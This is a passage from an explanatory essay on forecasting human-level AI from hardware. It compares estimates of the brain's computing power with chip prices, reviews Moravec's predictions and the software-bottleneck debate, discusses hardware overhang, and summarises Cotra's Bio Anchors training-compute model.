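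Rental prices give a higher figure, since they also cover power, buildings and the provider's profit. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) optimistically estimates that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from the early 2020s, does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOP/s. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, brain-equivalent computing costs $4.50 an hour on Carlsmith's figure, $45 on Kurzweil's and $450 on Bostrom's upper bound of 10<sup>17</sup>. The 10<sup>18</sup> emulation costs $4,500, about 26 times as much as with Google's chips at their purchase price. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has been growing by about 49% a year. At that rate, the choice between renting H100s and buying the cheapest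 chip moves the date of parity by about eight years.

Rents also rose during 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Silicon Data figures that put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. A budget of $100 an hour rented about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s in January but only about 3.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in August. If the brain is estimated at 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, that budget was enough to match it in January but not in August.

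The formula does not account for this, because it treats *R* as a steady rate of improvement. iXBT suggests that rents may have risen because more efficient AI models let an old chip do more useful work, so people will pay more for it. If so, better software can delay hardware parity, at least for a while.

### A brain at $1 million an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their paper in an Open Philanthropy essay contest about the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They used a far higher brain estimate, 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, because they thought Carlsmith had underestimated both the complexity of a neuron and how often it computes. Matching that would take 100,000 to a million H100s. They assumed a bulk price of $2.50 an hour per chip, about half the lowest cloud price at the time, and got a total of $250,000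 to $2.5 million an hour, or roughly $1 million.

Their price limit was also stricter than AI Impacts'. The machine had to do an hour of human work for $25, including a share of the cost of training it and, for physical jobs, of a robot body. The cost was at least five orders of magnitude too high. If chips kept improving by 27% a year for 15 years, performance per dollar would rise 38-fold, which would cut the cost by less than two orders of magnitude. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. They were very unsure how much computing AI would need, and gave an 80% chance that it would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. They gave a 16% chance of reaching $25 an hour by 2043, assuming that the necessary algorithms existed.

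The paper multiplies that 16% by nine other probabilities to get 0.4%. If affordable hardware were certain, the same calculation would give 2.5%. The brain estimate therefore contributes to the paper's low final probability, but the other nine steps, such as finding the algorithms and avoiding wars, together lower it more.

At Nebius's October 2026 price, the same H100s would cost $450,000 to $4.5 million an hour, which is more than the paper's 2023 assumption. Using the TPU v6e at its purchase price would lower the cost to between $17,000 and $170,000 an hour, still about 700 to 7,000 times the $25 limit.

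### What counts as affordable

The $2.6 million in AI Impacts' formula is a judgment about what a buyer would pay. In 1998, Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and that at the pace of progress then, this would happen in the 2020s. The biggest supercomputers at the time cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of his brain estimate. He expected their successors to pass it within ten years, but saw no point in using such a machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available more cheaply.

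Grace found this threshold hard to understand. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, and a human-level worker could earn several hundred times that. Grace thought somebody would build an AI by the time it cost around $1 million.

Multiplying the acceptable price by *k* makes parity arrive log<sub>*R*</sub> *k* years earlier. Raising it from $1,000 to $2.6 million makes parity arrive about 14 years earlier if prices fall tenfold every four years, and 34 to 55 years earlier at the slower rates that AI Impacts reported. The choice of price can therefore shift the date as much as a thousandfold difference between brain estimates.

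Grace has the better argument on wages, but Moravec had noticed that AI researchers weren't getting access to faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Research budgets shrank as fast as computers improved, so AI researchers moved from multimillion-dollar machines to $10,000 workstations that were no faster. Given that history, it was natural to ask when an ordinary researcher could afford a brain's worth of computing.

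Bostrom instead asked when the largest supercomputer would be fast enough, whatever it cost. In December 1997 the record was 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, about six doublings short of Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> and sixteen short of Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>17</sup>. Assuming that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate between 2004 and 2008 and his own between 2015 and 2024. Researchers working on general AI might wait up to another ten years for access to such a machine.

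Both dates turned out right. Bostrom noted in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate by reaching 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. He also wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. Japan's Fugaku had passed 10<sup>17</sup> by 2020.

Even for a computer between an ordinary researcher's and the world's largest, the date can depend on which price trend the forecaster extends. Sandberg and Bostrom asked when $1 million would buy enough computing for a brain emulation at the level of spikes, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. According to Grace, they got 2019 from the trend for supercomputers and 2042 from the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was too early, since that much computing costs about $4.4 million at the TPU v6e's price. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the price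 will fall to $1 million around 2030.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

People still argue about whether Moravec's forecasts failed, mainly those in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked brain-based forecasting in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In it, a fictional Moravec presents the book and announces strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts", reasoning that the brain does 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and that supercomputers will do as many by 2010. If Moravec had really predicted this, he would have been badly wrong.

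Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky was attributing to Moravec a claim he hadn't made. The relevant section of the book is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028.

The book supports Christiano. It gives 2010 as a date for hardware. Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, $10 million would buy a supercomputer powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be powerful enough by 2030. A publisher's summary of *Mind Children* (Moravec 1988) likewise says human equivalence will arrive within forty years. A Kirkus review from the time quotes Moravec's belief that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

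Moravec's later accounts give the same decade as *Mind Children*, but a price of $10,000 instead of $1,000. In the preface to his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he recalls that *Mind Children* predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he gives the date for such a computer as "about 2020 or 2030".

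Yudkowsky's reading has some logic, since someone who believes that brain-sized hardware is the main obstacle should expect human-level AI soon after the first brain-sized machine, which Moravec expected by 2010. But Moravec did not think AI researchers would be allowed to use that machine. He recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he worked out when a cheap machine would be fast enough. Yudkowsky's broader objection is that the computing needed for human-level AI depends on how much researchers know about building it, which is a separate question from what Moravec said about 2010.

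*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also gets the hardware record wrong. In a footnote, it credits Moravec with almost exactly predicting when a supercomputer would be able to do 10 trillion operations per second, and gives the actual year as 2008. Moravec himself mentions several such machines by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, well within the book's budget and six years before its predicted date.

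His forecasts did change over the years, mostly because he kept lowering the price.

| When Moravec made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | A crash program costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
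| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the target hardware price tenfold, so the target required a hundred times as much computing per dollar. His predicted date barely changed, because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before. According to Grace, Moravec thought in 2009 that progress had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

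The 1998 hardware forecast came true. In Ponce's chart, a graphics card from 2022 offers more than 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, so $1,000 bought more than 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which exceeds the roughly 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> that Moravec estimated was needed. In the 1998 preface, Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would have humanlike competence in forty years, in 2038, about a decade after he expected the hardware.

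### Which versions of parity have passed

The next table applies the AI Impacts formula to late-2026 prices. The "bought" columns use the TPU v6e's purchase price, and the "rented" column uses H100s at $4.50 an hour. Future dates assume performance per dollar grows 49% a year.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | $100 an hour, bought | $100 an hour, rented | $1,000 machine, bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Passed | Passed | Passed |
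| Carlsmith, 10<sup>15</sup> | Passed | Passed | 2031 |
| Kurzweil, 10<sup>16</sup> | Passed | Passed | 2036 |
| Bostrom, 10<sup>17</sup> | Passed | 2031 | 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes, 10<sup>18</sup> | 2028 | 2036 | 2048 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | 2040 to 2046 | 2048 to 2054 | 2060 to 2065 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behavior, 10<sup>22</sup> | 2051 | 2060 | 2071 |
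| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry, 10<sup>25</sup> | 2069 | 2077 | 2088 |

The later dates depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chip progress to slow, and noted that a transistor in Nvidia's H100 servers cost slightly more than one in the previous generation. At the rate they measured, 27% a year, every wait in the table would be about 1.7 times as long. Computing at the 10<sup>20</sup> estimate would then fall to $100 an hour in about 2048 with bought chips and 2062 with rented ones.

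By December 2026, brain-equivalent hardware costs less than a $100-an-hour worker on every estimate up to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, whether the buyer rents or owns the chips. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, it costs less only for an owner who gets the best price. On Moravec's estimate alone, $1,000 of hardware is enough to match the brain.

Under a looser price limit, current hardware can meet much higher brain estimates. Muehlhauser's general definition of human-level machine intelligence allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as a worker, which here means $1 million an hour. Renting enough H100s to provide 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s already costs less than half of that.

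Bostrom's test, which uses the largest machine that anyone can assemble, gives the earliest dates. AI developers no longer have to wait for access to a weapons laboratory's supercomputer. In 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy AI chips and expand its data centers, according to Asianet Newsable. If all the money went on servers with eight H100s each, at the 2023 price of about $349,000 per server, it would buy about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, close to the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range for the brain.

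## Whether capable software follows once the hardware exists

On many estimates of the brain's computing power, hardware parity has already passed. Whether that is a reason to expect human-level AI depends on an argument that Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found in the work of Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They reconstruct it in three steps:

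1. Within several decades, more processing power than a human brain has will be cheap.
2. If it were cheap, people would probably develop software with broadly human-level abilities within two more decades.
3. Therefore, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's conference talk, Sandberg (2010) called the first step "pretty plausible" and reported that critics usually attack the second. Even if the second step is true, the date of hardware parity doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive if that depends only on software progress.

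### Better machines, better programs

Moravec's evidence that capable software follows hardware came from fields where he could compare what programs did with how fast their computers ran. In machine vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complicated gray patches, as cruise missiles do, and 100 MIPS to keep a self-driving van on the road. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, as ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and ones that could learn an unusual typeface from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon University program running on about 115 MIPS could recognize any English speaker's speech within a vocabulary of several thousand words.

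A shortage of computing power would also explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. By Moravec's account, AI programs had only about 1 MIPS available to them for three decades. The available computing power then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive across the country and computers to take dictation. During those three decades, computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving while most of the field stagnated.

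Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how closely performance tracked computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in performance in Go, 88% in chess and up to 94% in weather forecasting. These percentages may overstate hardware's contribution. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so software progress that kept pace with hardware shows up in a simple comparison as an effect of hardware.

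In a 1998 comment on Moravec's essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that its examples were not a fair sample. He said many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and handwriting because they thought those fields needed too much computing power. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster chips would not necessarily help. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious reasoning, since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge. But he conceded that if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, something else would begin to limit their progress.

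Language models have since weakened Hanson's objection, because they acquire their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, which takes a lot of computing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance among the best models, but only 32% across all 809. Better methods also greatly reduced the compute needed for a modest score, including a 50-fold reduction among the major developers.

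Cheaper chips can't account for most of the progress among the top models. The training compute of the best-scoring model in this dataset grew roughly 5,000-fold in about two years. If performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, it would have risen only 2.2-fold in that time. Most of the rest must have come from developers using more chips for longer. The 5,000-fold figure overstates growth at the frontier, because it starts from Meta's Llama 2, when OpenAI already had the stronger GPT-4. Moravec and the others expected falling prices to bring brain-scale computing to AI researchers, but in the 2020s bigger budgets contributed much more.

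More hardware can also increase the advantage of better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers extrapolated a gap of about 77 times at the amounts of computing in use by 2017. Somebody who had invented the transformer in 1990 would have seen a much smaller advantage and might have abandoned it. The models in the study had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so applying the result to modern systems is a long extrapolation. But Moravec had noticed the same pattern in the 1990s. Carefully handwritten programs worked best at 1 MIPS, but programs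 that learned from data overtook them at 100 MIPS.

Grace drew a more cautious conclusion than Moravec. The brain may use easy algorithmic ideas, in which case human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody gathers enough hardware and tries, or it may use undiscovered ideas that no affordable amount of hardware can replace. Most possibilities lie between these two. Since nobody knows which is right, Grace called the arrival of human-level hardware a "disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to appear.

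### The case for a software bottleneck

Vinge based a 1993 forecast on hardware trends, but ten years later he noted that people might get the hardware and still not solve the software problem. Muehlhauser recounted this in a 2013 article for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were not a good guide. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

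By 2016 Muehlhauser was inclined to place "very little weight" on hardware extrapolation. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck. Forecasters who allowed extra time for software seemed to choose the number of years by intuition. The hardware argument has the same problem, since the paper allows programmers two decades to catch up with the hardware and Sandberg's summary of the talk allows three.

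Muehlhauser also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate hardware from software. Deep learning succeeded partly because its algorithms suited graphics chips designed for other purposes, and it is unclear how much of that success was due to the chips. He was not much reassured that hardware forecasts and expert surveys gave similar dates, because the experts may have been repeating Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, which had been famous for years.

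Muehlhauser quoted a comparison with the honeybee to illustrate how far software can lag behind hardware. Engineers had probably had a bee's worth of computing for quite a while, yet they could not build tiny robots that fend for themselves outdoors, find their own energy and build homes together. Moravec's conversion of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron gives a rough date for when that much computing became available. A bee's million or so neurons are worth about 1,000 MIPS, which AI programs had by about 1999 on the trend he described. The lag was therefore about 17 years and still growing when Muehlhauser wrote. Software wasn't the only cause, because a robot bee also needs motors, sensors and a power supply that fit into a body weighing about a tenth of a gram.

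Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware improves AI performance. In many domains they found the link "pretty weak," in Sandberg's words, though not absent, and better software often seemed to produce larger gains. Sandberg pointed out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

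The billionfold comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing goes with a roughly constant gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. With a lead of that size, the stronger player can expect to score about 80% against the weaker one. A billionfold increase is nine tenfold increases, so at the chess rate it is worth about 2,200 points. That is more than chess programs gained between 1956 and 1997, when their rating rose from about 800 to over 2,700. If other abilities behave like chess, a billionfold increase in hardware should not be expected to improve them a billionfold.

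Sandberg's explanation for the weak link is harder to dismiss. AI might depend on a series of rare inventions, each building on the last. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot replace a thousand people working for ten, because each experiment takes time and the next step depends on its result. Such progress is also hard to predict. In an example from Muehlhauser's 2013 article, the mathematician David Hilbert, lecturing in the early 1920s, expected everyone present to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and nobody to see a proof of a third conjecture. Instead, the third conjecture was proved within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved.

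Software progress can also be very fast. According to MIRI, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. This is a handpicked case, and other fields have moved very slowly. It suggests that the date of parity can matter less than Moravec thought, but it gives little support to the view that AI will take centuries. If algorithms for general intelligence improved at a similar rate, the software could easily be ready within two decades after parity, or well before it.

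### Human-level play before parity and after it

The hardware argument assumes that human-level AI could not arrive before hardware matches the brain. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, thought this was a mistake, because a machine can often do the same thing with better software and less hardware, or with worse software and more hardware. MoGo, a sophisticated Go program, played as well with 64 simulations as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024. The difference in computing was probably less than 16-fold, since each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing, but good software was clearly replacing some of the hardware. In 2006 Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. It raised a program to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board.

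Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec attributed to the brain. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, or more than 200 times Moravec's figure for the brain. The computing power needed for a task also falls as software improves. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a single desktop processor from 1994.

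Chess may not be a special case. The human brain did not evolve to play it, but as Grace pointed out, the brain did not obviously evolve to do AI research either. Machines might therefore take over AI research, with large economic effects, on hardware much less powerful than a brain.

A little arithmetic turns the substitution into years. Suppose the best available methods need *k* times as much computing as the brain does. If the methods stay the same while hardware gets cheaper by a factor of *R* each year, human-level AI becomes affordable

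$$\log_R k \text{ years after parity,}$$

or before parity if *k* is less than 1. With performance per dollar growing 49% a year, a *k* of 10 means a wait of about 6 years and a *k* of 10,000 means 23 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 80% range for the computing AI would need, four orders of magnitude either side of the brain's, spreads the likely arrival over 46 years, from 23 years before parity to 23 years after.

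Parity is a good predictor only if large differences in software quality save little hardware, so that *k* stays close to 1. In early 2015 Grace knew of no strong evidence either way and considered the chance of human-level AI around the time of parity only "moderately elevated." There is now some evidence from language models, though it concerns the computing used to train them rather than to run them. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. At 49% a year, hardware takes about nine years to improve 41-fold.

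### Learning from ten quiet years

An invented example shows how strongly an uneventful decade after parity should count against the theory that hardware is what matters most.

A forecaster considers three views. On the hardware-dominated view, to which the forecaster gives a 20% probability, there is a 90% chance of human-level AI within ten years of parity. On the mixed view (50%), the chance is 30%. On the software-dominated view (30%), it is 5%. Overall, the forecaster expects human-level AI within ten years of parity with a probability of

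$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 34.5\%.$$

More than half of that comes from the hardware-dominated view, although the forecaster considers it the least likely of the three. Parity can therefore be a disproportionately likely time for human-level AI to arrive, even if hardware probably isn't decisive.

Now suppose that ten years pass without human-level AI. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each view by the chance of an uneventful decade on that view, then divides by the total for all three. For the hardware-dominated view, this gives

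$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.655} \approx 3\%.$$

| View | Before | After, if parity certainly passed ten years ago | After, if there was a 50% chance that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-dominated | 20% | 3% | 13% |
| Mixed | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Software-dominated | 30% | 44% | 35% |

If the chance of human-level AI under each view is the same in the second decade as in the first, the forecaster's probability for the second decade is about 21%.

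The last column shows what happens when the forecaster doubts that parity has occurred at all. For simplicity, assume that human-level AI cannot arrive before parity. An uneventful decade was then certain if parity had not passed, so on the hardware-dominated view its probability rises from 10% to

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 55\%.$$

The quiet decade is now much less surprising, and the hardware-dominated view falls only to 13% instead of 3%.

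Someone certain of the hardware-dominated view would instead respond to those ten years by lowering the probability that parity has passed from 50% to about 9%, and would naturally conclude that the brain does more computing than people thought. Brain estimates span enough orders of magnitude to allow that conclusion. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, parity came by about 2008, and the years since then are strong evidence against the hardware-dominated view. Those years are hardly evidence at all if the figure is 10<sup>18</sup>, because parity has not come yet.

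The 90% in the example is probably too high for any real forecaster, because parity means only that people can afford to *run* a brain-sized system. Training one takes far more computing, and a decade in which nobody could afford the training is a poor test of whether hardware is decisive. The example also ignores partial progress. A decade in which AI improved rapidly but fell short of human level should lower confidence in the hardware-dominated view much less than a decade without progress.

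### Hardware overhang

If the software arrives late, chips will have kept improving in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Many such systems could then be running soon after the first. If the software comes first, the earliest systems will be expensive and will stay rare until hardware catches up.

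The size of the overhang depends on the software lag. Suppose a budget buys enough computing for one human-level system at parity, and the software arrives *L* years later. If the system needs as much computing as a brain, the same budget will then run

$$R^L \text{ copies.}$$

At 49% a year, that is about 54 copies after ten years and 2,900 after 20. At the faster pace of tenfold every four years, it is 100,000 copies after 20 years.

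Shulman and Sandberg concluded from this that human-level AI would have more sudden effects if it came late. They had in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and so on. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its developers can afford, and the explosion can at first go only as fast as the hardware supply grows. If software is the limit, the developers can run thousands of copies right away. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and gradual. He considered a late, sudden explosion dangerous because societies would be unprepared and whoever got there first would have a strong incentive to skimp on safety.

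The argument assumes that the missing software arrives all at once. If AI instead improves in small steps, weaker systems will already be running on much of the hardware and changing the economy before the first human-level one exists. There is also little historical evidence for sudden catch-up. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) considers a related case, in which governments ban AI progress for five years and then lift the ban, letting developers suddenly train much larger systems. It looks for similar jumps in other technologies and finds none.

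But there might be an overhang even if the software arrives as soon as the hardware allows. Modern systems take far more computing to train than to run, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the hardware to run many copies. Shulman and Sandberg had assumed that such a project would have little computing left over for more copies. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky estimated that the computing used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) likewise predicts that the hardware that trains an AGI based on language models could run millions of copies at once.

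This undermines a policy that some people concerned about AI risk used to favor. They wanted to advance AI as fast as possible so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's computing power, leaving no overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) rejects the policy for a different reason, arguing that researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. Sandberg had considered slowing the improvement of chips instead, but doubted that anyone would want to.

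An estimate of the brain's computing power can be useful even to someone who thinks that matching it in hardware doesn't predict when human-level AI will come. If such an AI needs about as much computing power as a brain, the estimate shows how many copies could run at once on a given amount of hardware. The $40 billion that Musk said SpaceX had secured for chips and data centers could buy about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. That would run 900,000 human-level systems if each needed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but only nine if each needed 10<sup>20</sup>.

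## Counting the computing needed for training

In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran at 40 times Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it. Developers now create their most capable programs by using computing and data to *train* neural networks. They fill a network with random parameters, give it an example, measure how wrong its answer is, and nudge every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. After enough repetitions the network can do the task.

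That suggests forecasters could improve hardware forecasts by asking when somebody will be able to afford to train a brain-sized system, instead of predicting when a machine could run one and then guessing how long the software will lag.

In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the computing needed to train transformative AI. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux and asked readers not to share the main graphs widely. The report still became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, usually under the name "Bio Anchors".

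Cotra asked in what year a project could afford to train a single model that, copied many times, would amount to transformative AI. Epoch AI explained in a 2022 summary that the answer depends on how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for it.

### How big a training run

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain and raised it tenfold, to 10<sup>16</sup>, assuming that AI would use computing less efficiently than a brain does. This assumption rested on rough comparisons between natural and artificial systems. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, a long walk-through of Cotra's report, was baffled by one comparison, between a program that plays the video game StarCraft and a honeybee with similar computing power, in which the two were rated about equally impressive.

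If each parameter accounts for about 10 FLOP/s, a model of this size has 10<sup>15</sup> parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra used the results of past machine-learning projects to estimate how many.

The hardest thing to estimate was how long each example has to be. Cotra called this the *effective horizon length*, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For a language model, that is three or four words. A slot machine player finds out within a second whether a pull paid off, while the founder of a company may wait ten years for a result. A model learning to write books has a short horizon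 if it can learn by practicing single sentences, but a long one if it can learn only from verdicts on whole books.

With a horizon of *H* subjective seconds, the training run takes about

$$H \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Even at *H* = 1, a model that uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second would need 10<sup>14</sup> seconds of experience, or about three million years. Cotra didn't know the right value of *H*, so she considered three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude. She also estimated the total in three other ways, which either leave out *H* or use a much smaller model.

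| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
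| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All computing by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. These weights come from Alexander. Epoch AI reverses two of them, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

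The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time it runs. A brain that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only about ten times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the largest systems of the time should already have been close to transformative if so little computing were enough.

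For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and the computing done by each:

$$10^{16}\text{ s} \times 10^{20} \times 10^{5}\text{ FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\text{ FLOP}.$$

This counts every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals are too rare to matter to the total.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and that researchers might do the same. Alexander found this the strangest of the six anchors, because most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence and one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours.

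### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a medium-horizon run would have cost $3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, many times more money than exists. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years.
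- The largest budget for a training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about 0.5% of its GDP at its peak.

A rough version of the calculation fits on one line. If prices and computing requirements both halve every 2.5 years, the cost of the medium-horizon run in 2045 is

$$\frac{\$3 \times 10^{17}}{2^{25/2.5} \times 2^{25/2.5}} \approx \$300 \text{ billion}.$$

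One percent of US GDP was about $200 billion when Cotra wrote. With 3% annual growth, it would reach about $400 billion by about 2045, when the training run would become affordable. Cotra's overall median was later because she put a third of the weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors and on the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

In the full model, the chance that the training would be affordable was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when a shortage of data or slow safety testing might hold a project back even if it had enough computing. She thought the model underestimated the chance in the distant future, because researchers would probably have found some other route by then.

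### Why the date was too late

By early 2026 few people still found a forecast of 2052 plausible. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) put the usual range of forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2022 Cotra had already moved her forecast to 2040. Most of the assumptions that critics had mocked held up well, including the most important one, that developers would keep getting better AI by training larger models with more computing.

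The main error was in the growth of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms since a reference year. If training compute quadruples and better algorithms make each operation as useful as three were before, effective compute grows twelvefold.

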